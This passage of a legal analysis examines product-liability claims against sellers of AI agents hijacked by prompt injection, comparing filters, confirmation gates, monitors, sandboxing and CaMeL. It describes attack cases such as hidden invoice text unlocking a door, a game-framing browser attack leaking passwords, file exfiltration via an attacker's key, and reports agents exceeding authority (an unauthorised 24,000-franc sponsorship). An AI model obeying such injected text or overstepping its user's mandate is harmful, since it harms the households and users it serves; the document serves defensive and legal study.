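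All of this depends on the software around the model correctly labeling each piece of text with its source. If a label is wrong, a model that trusts it will give a stranger's text the user's authority. *When Context Gets Root* explains that attackers have exploited this by forging labels. Developers also mislabel text themselves. Wallace and colleagues noted that developers typically put outside text in the same message as their own instructions, and advised them to keep the two apart.

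The owner therefore has a promising claim against a careless deployer. If the deployer's software passed the invoice to the model as though she had typed it, the safer design is to label the invoice correctly. This costs almost nothing, and her expert can point to the code that needed changing.

### Filters

A filter is a separate program that checks a text before it reaches the agent's model and classifies it as safe or unsafe. If the filter flags the invoice, the invoice never reaches the assistant. Three of the four filters that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* are small language models trained on a mix of harmless text and known attacks. A seller can add a filter without changing the main model. Microsoft, for example, uses a filter called Prompt Shields alongside other protections, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press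 AI Weak Spots*.

The main drawback of filtering is false alarms, which can cost more than the attacks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a family receives 5,000 messages a year and that two contain planted payment instructions. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages will raise about 50 false alarms. If the owner spends 30 seconds on each, and her time is worth $30 an hour, they cost her $12.50 a year. In the earlier calculation for version A, the attacks cost a typical user $4 a year, so this filter would not be worth having even if it caught every attack. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the cost of false alarms drops to $1.25. A filter that stopped 80% of the attacks would then save $3.20 and be worth having, provided it was cheap to run.

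### The developers' own figures

AI developers publish system cards, which report how a new model performed in safety tests. Anthropic's cards give prompt injection results by setting and number of attempts. The table draws on VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, its earlier report about Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. "Extended thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

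| Model and date of card | Setting | Attempts or scenarios | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Restricted coding environment | 200 attempts | 0% without extra safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a computer through its screen, extended thinking | 1 attempt | 17.8% without extra safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a computer through its screen, extended thinking | 200 attempts | 78.6% without extra safeguards, 57.1% with them |
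| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Browser, extended thinking | Rate per attempt | 31.5% without extra safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | General injection test by Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The setting can matter more than the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while writing code, but 17.8% of first attempts succeeded while it was operating a computer. Repeated attempts raised the attacker's success rate, but by less than they would have if each had an independent 17.8% chance of success. In that case, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. It reached that level only after 200, so some test cases must have been much harder to break than others.

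Opus 5's zero is a strong result, but it doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a model that failed 2.3% of the time would resist all of them about one time in 20. Anthropic has since released newer models, including the one it presents in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so these figures don't describe its latest model.

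Comparing different sellers' products is harder. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in one short section, which dealt with known attacks on connectors (the links between the model and outside services). A claimant can't compare a score on those attacks alone with Anthropic's figures and conclude that one product was safer.

### Attackers who adapt

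Testing a defence against known attacks may reveal little about how it will handle new ones. Nasr and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks and let attackers adapt to each. An attacker would try a text, look at the result, revise the text and try again. Some attackers were programs, and others were among the more than 500 people who entered an online competition. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The rate rose above 90% for most of the defences when attackers could adapt.

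Models trained to resist injections did badly in the new test. Against one of them, Meta SecAlign, 96% of attacks succeeded, compared with 2% in a standard test. Every attack succeeded against StruQ, another trained defence, mostly because the attacking program made its text look like a system prompt. Filters did little better. Attackers beat three of them, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time. Combining filters did not solve the problem.

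Nasr and colleagues tested whether defences could be broken, not how much effort it took. They gave their attackers large computing resources, and in the automated filter tests the attacker could see how suspicious the filter rated each attempt. A criminal who sends the same doctored invoice to thousands of households gets much less help. Nasr and colleagues themselves think filters have practical value against unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of what a family faces. The seller will cite the study to argue that better training or filtering would have made no difference, but a filter is worth having even if a skilled attacker can get past it.

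The study also weakens sellers' common defence that a near-zero score on a public test proves their design is reasonable. The owner's lawyer is likely to ask whether anyone had tried to break the product with attacks made for it.

### Whether some attacks must always get through

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that training cannot fully solve the problem. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of the department has approved it. If that is true, the agent should act on the email, and if it is false, the email is an attack. The wording is the same in both cases, so a defender must either let some attacks through or block some legitimate requests.

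Their proof is short. Take two situations that look identical to the agent, one in which an action is appropriate and one in which an attacker has faked the same appearance. The agent can't tell them apart, so it acts with the same probability, p, in both. Its chance of carrying out the attack is p, and its chance of blocking the legitimate request is 1 − p:

p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two error rates must be 50% or more, however well the developer trained the model.

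The proof is correct, but it applies only where such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this and add that further checks can remove the ambiguity. An invoice with a new account number for the plumber is a real example, because plumbers do change banks. The invoice in version C is not an example, because it is hard to think of a legitimate bill that contains a command in invisible text to open the front door. An assistant that always refused such a command would block almost nothing the family wanted.

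The proof also gives both errors equal weight, which the risk-utility test does not. Let q be the share of ambiguous messages that are attacks, L the loss from obeying an attack, and c the cost of refusing a genuine request. Refusing is the better policy whenever

q × L > (1 − q) × c

If obeying an attack leads to a $500,000 injury and refusing a genuine message costs $100 for a missed repair visit, the assistant should refuse if more than about one such message in 5,000 is an attack. A seller can't excuse an assistant that obeys attacks by saying that a stricter one would sometimes have been a nuisance.

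The paper's experiments are more worrying than its proof. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one model write emails to make an email assistant send a reply its user had not authorised. The attacking model was given the assistant's system prompt and could revise its emails over three runs of up to 15 rounds each. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1% for the original emails. Emails written to work on Claude Sonnet 4.6 also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

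Two versions of Prompt Guard, a filter made by Meta, did about as well as guessing at separating emails with a false claim of authority from nearly identical harmless ones. That isn't surprising, since the emails contained none of the usual attack phrases and the filters had no access to what the user had asked for. But the most common trick was a message forged to look as if it came from the user, and ordinary software might catch some of those by checking the user's sent mail.

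The seller could also cite the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber security agency. According to Superalign, the agency has warned that injection may never be fully solved at the model level. Like OpenAI's similar statement, this warning is also a reason not to rely on the model alone.

### One vendor's fix

A rival product that withstands the same attack would be useful evidence for the owner. In July 2026 LayerX, which sells browser security, announced a technique that it said had worked on all six AI browsers and extensions it tried. Its post, *New BioShocking attack manipulates AI browser into data theft* (2026), describes a malicious web page that convinces the agent it is playing a game. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* reports that the agent then stops treating its safety rules as real. In LayerX's controlled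 test, the agents copied login details and passed them to the attacker.

LayerX told the six vendors about the attack between October 2025 and January 2026. TweakTown's *Security researchers trick AI browsers into revealing passwords using BioShock-inspired prompt injection* reports that only OpenAI produced a working fix, for its Atlas browser. Anthropic tried to patch its Claude extension for Chrome, but the patch reportedly failed. PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords* adds that Perplexity declined to act and the three smaller vendors did not respond.

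Atlas does much the same job as the other browsers, so someone harmed by this attack through one of them could offer Atlas as the alternative design, as the injured worker in Rhode Island did with the better-guarded pulley. OpenAI's fix is good evidence that stopping this attack was feasible once the fix was released, but it is weaker evidence for earlier dates. The claimant would also have to find out what OpenAI changed. A filter for one kind of game might be easy to copy but just as easy to evade, as Perplexity found when Zenity got round its first patch. If OpenAI instead kept the agent away from login details, the fix would protect against many attacks but would not be an example of better training or filtering.

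Anthropic could say that it tried to fix the problem and found it hard, which supports a defence that no fix was readily available. A vendor that knew about the attack and did nothing has no such evidence, and a jury in a negligence claim might hold its inaction against it.

LayerX's result doesn't contradict the zero that Anthropic later reported for Opus 5, because LayerX had contacted the vendors months before that model came out. But it suggests caution about any test score, since a vendor can only test for attacks that somebody has thought of.

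### Proving that it would have worked

The cost of better training and filtering is easy to justify, because a developer trains a model once for all its customers and a small filter is relatively simple to add. Researchers had published both methods by 2024, so a company selling an assistant in 2026 can't say the methods were beyond the state of the art.

Causation is the weak point in the owner's claim, and Anthropic's figures show how much the evidence for it can vary. In the browser test of Opus 4.8, the extra safeguards cut the success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%, stopping about 98% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. That would be enough even in a state that requires the safer design to have prevented the harm. When Opus 4.6 faced 200 attempts while operating a computer, the safeguards cut the rate from 78.6% to 57.1%, stopping only about 27%. On those figures, the owner could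 not show that the safeguards would probably have prevented her harm. She also may not know how many attempts the attacker made.

She can avoid some of this uncertainty if her expert runs the actual invoice through a filter that was on the market at the time. The seller's best answer, based on the study by Nasr and colleagues, is that the attacker would have written a different invoice if the assistant had used that filter. This is plausible if the attacker targeted this family and could watch the results, but much less so if he sent the same text to thousands of people.

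Better training is harder to test this way, because the better-trained model may not exist. The expert could try the invoice on the seller's next version or a competitor's model, but these differ from the old one in many other ways, and the seller will say one of those differences explains the result.

Training can also create new dangers, which the seller may raise as Ford did with its stiffer seats. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested the 70-billion-parameter version of SecAlign against the Llama model it was built from. The user had asked only for a summary, but the emails contained text saying that the assistant already had permission to reply. The original model sent a reply 54.0% of the time, and SecAlign did so 88.2% of the time. When told to report suspicious emails, SecAlign flagged 54.6% of the injections in a separate set, compared with 89.8% for the original. These results concern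 one training method, and the assistant's instructions allowed it to act without asking where appropriate. They are still enough to make a jury doubt that more safety training always makes a product safer.

A claim about training or filtering is therefore strongest against a company that left out something specific, such as a deployer that switched off safeguards its supplier had provided. If a developer already trains and filters as well as its competitors, the owner would be asking for a better model that she can't describe. She would have a better case if she challenged what the assistant could do without her approval.

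## Confirmation gates and warnings as an alternative design

A confirmation gate works even if an injection completely fools the model. Hidden text may lead the household assistant to try to unlock the front door, but the door stays locked until someone in the family agrees. The seller's best reply is that people approve almost any request from a computer.

### What makes the agent stop

Gates differ in what triggers them:

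- **Every action.** The agent asks before each step that could change something. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long came close to this by asking before it ran a command or modified a file.
- **Listed actions.** The seller lists high-stakes actions, such as payments, deletions and unlocking doors. The agent does everything else on its own.
- **Flagged actions.** A monitor, usually another AI model, checks each proposed action. It lets safe ones through and blocks risky ones or refers them to a person.

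In the household example, a gate on every action might make the owner answer forty requests to file a message or save an attachment before she gets one to unlock the door. With a gate only on listed actions, she would get a few payment requests and then the request to unlock the door, which would look strange in the middle of paying bills.

A monitor's performance depends on what it can see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the documents the agent has opened, so hidden text can't influence it directly. In version C, this monitor would compare a request to pay bills with a command to unlock a door, an obvious mismatch. The mismatch would be just as obvious in version B, where the command is to delete the family's photographs.

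In version A, however, the monitor would receive a request to pay bills followed by a payment. Anthropic concedes that its monitor can't identify where the agent found a detail the user never mentioned. The monitor therefore couldn't distinguish an account number taken from the plumber's bill from one taken from an attacker's hidden text, and would probably let the payment through.

### What the person has to see

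A prompt that reads "Allow the assistant to continue?" gives the owner no basis for a decision. To approve a payment, she needs to know the payee, the amount, the account number and whether the family has paid that account before. To approve unlocking a door, she needs to know which door it is and what task the assistant was doing when it asked.

The software that carries out the action should write this description, because a hijacked model might describe unlocking the door as "completing the payment." In one scenario from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, a planted email told the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The user saw a summary that looked ordinary but lacked the urgent message. Most agents keep a record of their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues think these records are too long and complex for people to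 inspect effectively.

Anthropic's monitor avoids the same problem by ignoring the agent's own explanations, which might be persuasive but wrong. A confirmation prompt shown to a person should leave them out too.

A confirmation prompt can fail even when it is accurate. If an invoice gives a new account number for the family's plumber, the person approving the payment can't tell from the number whether he has changed banks. A note that the family has never paid this account would at least give that person a reason to call him.

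### How often people catch a bad action

Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's first account of the monitor, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These figures prove little by themselves, since most of the commands were probably harmless. The later article also reports a more informative experiment, in which a research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Anthropic's monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

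Testers also grew less careful, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each extra prompt therefore takes up the user's time and makes the other prompts less effective. If the same pattern held in a household, a seller that added a prompt for every filed email could make users less likely to catch a dangerous command to unlock the front door.

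These results are a serious problem for a claimant. In the earlier calculation for version A, a gate that caught 13.6% of attacks instead of 80% would prevent 54 cents of loss a year, less than its $1 cost. The claim would also fail on causation, because a gate that stops about one attack in seven probably would not have stopped the one that harmed her.

She can point out that Anthropic published the study to justify replacing approval prompts with its monitor, and that it benefits when its agents work longer without stopping. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone guarding her home. Fatigue can't fully explain the commands they missed, since they missed about five in six even early in a session. Computer commands are also hard to read, whereas anyone can understand a request to unlock the front door.

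Users do look harder at some requests. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval but 3% of individual permission requests, although people may reject a plan simply because they want something else. The owner's expert could settle the point by repeating the experiment with ordinary householders and a prompt about a door.

The study also suggests that asking a person about every action adds little to a good monitor. The testers caught only six dangerous commands that the monitor missed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

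Monitors also make mistakes. Anthropic's missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A broad request such as "Pay whatever is due" could cause this mistake.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test injections directly, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with the monitor. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without it, so the models already resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show the effect of a monitor more clearly. With full access, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded, and with OpenAI's automatic reviewer 5.83% did, a reduction of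 about 69%. A claimant could use these figures to argue that a monitor would probably have prevented her harm, though the attackers had prepared their texts against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to these defences.

### Why a warning is not enough

The seller may say that it told users to check what the assistant was doing. Under comment l to section 2 of the Third Restatement, a seller that can reasonably design a danger out of its product generally has to do so, and can't rely on a warning that leaves much of the danger in place. *Do Warnings Make a Product Safe?*, in *In Compliance Magazine*, gives the usual reason, that people do not always follow warnings.

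In *Uniroyal Goodrich v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic ignored a label that warned against mounting a 16-inch tire on a larger rim, and the tire exploded. The Texas Supreme Court followed comment l and upheld the finding of a design defect, because a jury could decide that the maker should have used a safer design even though the label warned of the danger.

So advice to avoid broad requests would not excuse a seller that left out an inexpensive confirmation gate on the front door. But a gate depends on people's attention, and if nearly everyone clicks through it, it is not much better than a warning. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* notes a similar concern, that too many warnings may desensitise users. A seller can't satisfy its duty by adding prompts it knows people don't read.

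### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The closest case about relying on a human supervisor involves Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator and going 62 miles an hour when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

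Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* identifies two main theories of design defect. The first is that drivers could turn Autopilot on where it was not meant to work, including the two-lane road where a driver named McGee crashed. The second is that Tesla did too little to make sure drivers were watching the road. If a driver ignored the car's warnings, Autopilot locked him out, but he could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive. Tesla called each lockout a "strikeout", and McGee had 23 of them in three months.

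The plaintiffs proposed alternative designs, such as restricting the system to suitable roads, as General Motors already did with Super Cruise. One of the plaintiffs' experts also suggested suspending automatic steering for a week after three forced shutdowns.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida replied in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) that an injury can have several legal causes, and that a jury could find from the evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent. Messages on the car's screen told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but because they did not mention the risk of injury or death, she considered them closer to instructions than to warnings. By that standard, "Review each action before approving" is only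 an instruction, and a warning would need to mention the danger, as in "Hidden text in an email could make this assistant unlock your home."

In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was roughly $43 million out of about $129 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

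Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups argue that carmakers did not customarily include the missing safeguards in 2019 and that the danger of distracted driving was obvious. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the judgment, or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

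For now, the case supports a claimant who argues that the seller should have expected her to stop paying attention. Anthropic's figures strengthen that argument, because a company that knows its users approve 97% of prompts would struggle to argue that a careless approval was unforeseeable. The Chamber's point about custom is also weaker for agents, since approval prompts were already common in 2026.

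The division of fault could still hurt the owner. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, a driver who was 67% at fault and sued for his own injuries would recover nothing in most states. Suppose the owner suffers a $500,000 injury after approving the door prompt without reading it, and a jury finds her 67% at fault. She would get nothing in those states and $165,000 in a state that only reduces her damages in proportion to her fault. The owner's carelessness would not reduce the damages awarded to a guest who had no part in the approval, though the guest might have to collect part of them from the owner.

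A driver is a poor model for the owner in other ways. McGee admitted he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet if he had looked up, whereas the owner can't see the hidden text. McGee had to supervise the car continuously, but people buy a household assistant so they don't have to watch it. An attacker can also plan around the owner's habits, for example by making the assistant ask for approval of several harmless actions before the harmful one.

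The car kept going when McGee stopped paying attention, but the door stays locked if the owner ignores a prompt. This difference helps the seller, since nothing goes wrong unless the owner approves the action. A prompt that plainly says the assistant is about to unlock the front door protects both the family and the seller. It gives the owner as clear a view of the danger as McGee had, so a jury may blame her for saying yes.

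### When the user switches approvals off

Many users choose not to be asked for approval. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all approval prompts bypassed, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for computer commands. One setting that bypasses the prompts is called "dangerously-skip-permissions". If an injection then causes harm, the seller will argue that the user misused or modified the product, and either can be a defence to a design claim.

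Neither label fits well when the seller provided the switch. Choosing a setting the seller offers is an expected use of the product, and so many people do it that the seller can't claim to be surprised. "Modification" would fit better if a user rewrote the software to remove a gate the seller had made permanent.

The user's choice still matters in assigning fault. Someone who turns on a setting with "dangerously" in its name has had some warning, and a jury could reduce his damages or find that he accepted the risk. But the name doesn't identify the danger. A person who clicks "don't ask again" after approving a water bill has even less reason to think he has given up control of his front door. The seller could make that choice safer by applying it only to payments of a similar amount to the same payee.

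When the seller turns the monitor on by default, a user who has never changed the settings hasn't waived anything, so the seller would have to defend the monitor as a reasonable design. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the monitor the default, in place of routine approval prompts, for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Anthropic has good evidence that this design is reasonable for coding, but it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

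A guest injured by an intruder has not agreed to any setting. The owner might be partly responsible for the injury because she switched off the gate, but her decision would not by itself excuse a seller that let her switch it off for a front door.

### Dividing responsibility by type of interaction

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a more systematic way to divide responsibility between users and developers. It starts from how the person and the agent were working together when the harm occurred:

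- **Pure tool use.** The person controls each step, and ordinary product liability law applies.
- **Collaborative planning.** Either the person sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, or the agent gives advice that the person carries out.
- **Autonomous drift.** The agent pursues something with no logged connection to the person's goal.

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Yao treats this as collaborative planning because the sponsorship, though unauthorised, was a means to the man's goal. The man resembles a client who hires an independent contractor, and clients are generally not liable for how a contractor does the job. Responsibility may therefore fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent make such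 a commitment without a spending cap or a confirmation gate.

Version A looks similar, since the assistant was supposed to pay bills. In version C, nothing connects the bills to the front door, so Yao would call the agent's act autonomous drift. The user would then bear no responsibility for it, and the developer would be strictly liable for a design defect.

The contractor comparison concerns whether a user must compensate someone else, but the owner is usually the victim. She would use it mainly to persuade a jury to assign her little of the fault, or to defend herself if the injured guest sued her.

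The categories also fit attacks imperfectly, because none of Yao's four examples involves one. An attacker could write in the invoice that an electrician must get in to read the meter before the family can pay the bill. Opening the door would then look like a step towards paying, and the case might count as collaborative planning instead of drift. It makes little sense for the seller's liability to depend on how the attacker worded the invoice.

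Yao's gate requirement avoids this problem because it applies in both categories. Before any action that is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money, or has legal consequences, the agent must describe its plan and get the user's approval. A user can relax this requirement by choosing an autonomous mode, and if her choice is informed and specific, it may increase her share of the fault. But the design can still be defective if a single setting gives the agent permission for everything.

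Yao would also require developers or deployers to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, actions and approvals. If a company's records were missing, courts could draw conclusions against it. These rules would help the owner prove what the assistant asked her and whether she could have understood it.

### Which actions justify a gate

The owner's best proposal is to require confirmation before the assistant unlocks the front door. The assistant rarely needs to unlock the door, the possible injury is serious, and a family member can understand the request at once. She still has to show that she would probably have refused, which is easier if the request would have appeared while the assistant was paying bills. Requiring a code instead of a button press would make careless approval less likely.

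A gate on permanent deletion is nearly as strong if it shows what will be deleted. Most people would stop at a request to delete 14,000 family photographs, but not necessarily at one to "clear unused data". For payments, the assistant could ask for confirmation only before it pays an account for the first time, so regular bills go through without interruption. That gate could pass the risk-utility test, although the economic loss rule remains an obstacle in version A.

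Someone harmed by a coding agent should propose a design in which a monitor checks routine commands and the programmer personally approves a few serious ones, such as deleting a live database. This is a much more convincing alternative than a prompt for each command, because these agents may run hundreds of commands in a day, and Anthropic's study suggests that a programmer would approve most of the dangerous ones.

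Confirmation gates are least useful when the harmful action looks ordinary. An agent can leak a password by opening a web address that contains the password in encoded form, and a person asked to approve that address would see only a long string of characters. To prevent this kind of theft, the seller would have to limit what the agent can read or where it can send information.

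## Sandboxing and limited authority as an alternative design

The owner of the household assistant can also argue that the seller gave it too much power. She would propose a safer design that limits what the assistant can do when hidden text fools the model, as it sometimes will. If the assistant can't reach the front door lock while it is handling email, no wording in the invoice can make it unlock the door. This makes causation much easier to prove than with training or filtering, because the seller can't reply that the attacker would have succeeded anyway by writing a better invoice.

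### Sandboxes, permissions and short-lived credentials

Sandboxing means running the agent where it can reach only listed files, sites and tools. Ordinary software enforces the list, so persuading the model does not change what it can reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the sandbox in Claude Code. Commands inside it can read files, but they can write only within the project's folder and have no network access by default. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent could work inside it mostly without asking.

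A product's sandbox may restrict only part of what its agent can do. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts commands but not the agent's file tools or its connections to outside services. To restrict those too, the user has to run the whole program in a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files).

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folder the user has chosen. The folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable with deletion blocked. Blocking deletion is close to a ready-made alternative design for version B, in which the assistant deletes the family's photographs. The agent might still ruin a photograph by overwriting it, so the seller should also keep earlier copies.

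Sandboxing is one way to apply least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. An assistant that is paying bills needs the inbox and a payment tool, but not the door lock. The seller could give it access to the lock only when the owner has asked about the door. Short-lived credentials apply the same principle to passwords. In Cowork, the user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine, which gets a token with limited powers for that session. Revoking the token does not affect the user's own login.

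None of this stops an agent from misusing a power it is supposed to have. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that if a sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message. Version A has the same problem, since paying people is the assistant's job.

Anthropic's Cowork agent has to contact Anthropic's servers in order to work, so its network filter allowed traffic to them. Outsiders reported an attack that used a malicious file containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent uploaded the user's files to that account, and the filter let them through because the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting any key except the one issued for the session. A claimant could cite the fix to show that a narrow restriction is feasible, and a seller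 could cite the attack to show that even a careful sandbox can have vulnerabilities.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Some combinations of powers are much more dangerous than others. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties in any session: it processes untrusted content, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should be supervised, for example by requiring a person's approval.

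Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam telling it to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The developer could block this attack by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, denying it access to private data, or requiring a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient.

The household assistant has all three properties when it pays bills, because it reads strangers' email, holds payment details and sends money. If it couldn't read strangers' email, it couldn't pay a new plumber, and without payment details it couldn't pay anyone. The practical choice is to limit its outward actions, for example by letting it pay approved accounts on its own and requiring it to ask before paying any others. The front door lock is worse because it adds two of the properties at once, access to a sensitive system and the ability to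 change something in the world. An assistant that reads strangers' email therefore breaks the rule as soon as the seller connects it to the lock, unless someone supervises it.

The rule also allows for useful agents, because an agent can change its powers partway through a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files. But Meta presents the rule as a supplement to other protections and warns that a compliant design can still fail if the user blindly confirms a warning.

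### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a more precise design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It tracks individual pieces of data instead of restricting a whole session. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how its parts divide the work:

1. One model, the planner, receives the user's request but none of the untrusted content. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and in what order.
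2. A second model, the reader, extracts information from untrusted content. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It labels each value with where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the seller's policies and either allows the call or blocks it.

If the owner asks the assistant to pay whatever is due, the planner might write something like this:

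```
for message in unread_messages():
    bill = reader("Find the payee, account, amount and due date", message)
    if bill.is_due:
        pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

In version C, the hidden text tells the assistant to unlock the front door. Only the reader processes that text, and the reader can't unlock anything. The reader could return a false account number or due date, but it can't add a line to the program, and no line in the program unlocks the door. The attack fails however the attacker words it, and so does the command to delete photographs in version B.

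Version A is harder because the program already includes a payment. The hidden text can make the reader return the attacker's account number instead of the plumber's. CaMeL's protection then depends on the policy for payments and on the label recording that the number came from an email.

Nikolaou and colleagues describe one such policy, which forbids payments whose recipient or amount derives from untrusted content. This would stop the theft but also prevent the assistant from paying any bill it received by email, since the amount due is in the bill. A more useful policy would let the assistant take the amount from the bill, up to a limit, but require it to ask the owner before paying any account she has not already approved. For version A, then, CaMeL mostly provides a reliable way to decide when a confirmation gate is needed.

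### What happened in tests

Researchers often test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 harmless tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace messages, with attacks planted in what the agent reads. Tallam and Miller cite a 67% completion rate from the first version of the CaMeL paper, but results vary widely with the model and the set-up.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted AgentDojo so that a lead agent delegates work to several specialised ones. They ran 949 attacks against each of five models, with these attack success rates:

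| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Extended CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

On GPT-4.1, CaMeL stopped almost 99% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which would satisfy any state's test of causation. On GPT-5.5, none of the attacks worked even without CaMeL. A seller could argue that a good model makes a design like CaMeL unnecessary, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that these attacks were not adapted to the model and that stronger ones have succeeded against every leading model tested.

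In every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL, the lead agent copied text from an untrusted source into its message to another agent, whose planner treated the whole message as a trusted request. A deployer that connects several well-protected agents can therefore create a weakness that none of them had alone. The extended version sends the untrusted text through a separate channel, which keeps it out of the planner's input.

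*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) presents a different design and tests it on AgentDojo. The system gives the model a short summary and a reference number in place of a private document. A separate program carries out an action only if the action exactly matches the approved request. With GPT-4o mini, the protected agent completed 60.8% of the harmless tasks, compared with 70.1% for an undefended agent. The attack success rate fell from 31.5% to 0.64%.

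Both sets of results come from people with a stake in them. Ma and Schmid tested their own design, and Ilia Shumailov of AI Sequrity Company co-wrote both the original CaMeL paper and the Peters-Gill paper. A court would need tests of the assistant the family bought.

### What still gets through

CaMeL can't verify whether a document is true. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which a recipient's address taken from an email keeps its untrusted label from then on. The label records where the address came from, not whether it is correct. If the owner says, "Pay the plumber using the details in his email," and the details are false, an interpreter that allows the payment is still doing what she asked, because she authorised the agent to rely on those details.

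CaMeL also treats whatever the user types as trusted. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested the same weakness in Claude Code by tricking a colleague into pasting a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. CaMeL's planner would have included the theft in its program because the instruction came from the user. A network sandbox would have blocked the transfer, so a claimant has good reason to propose both CaMeL and a sandbox.

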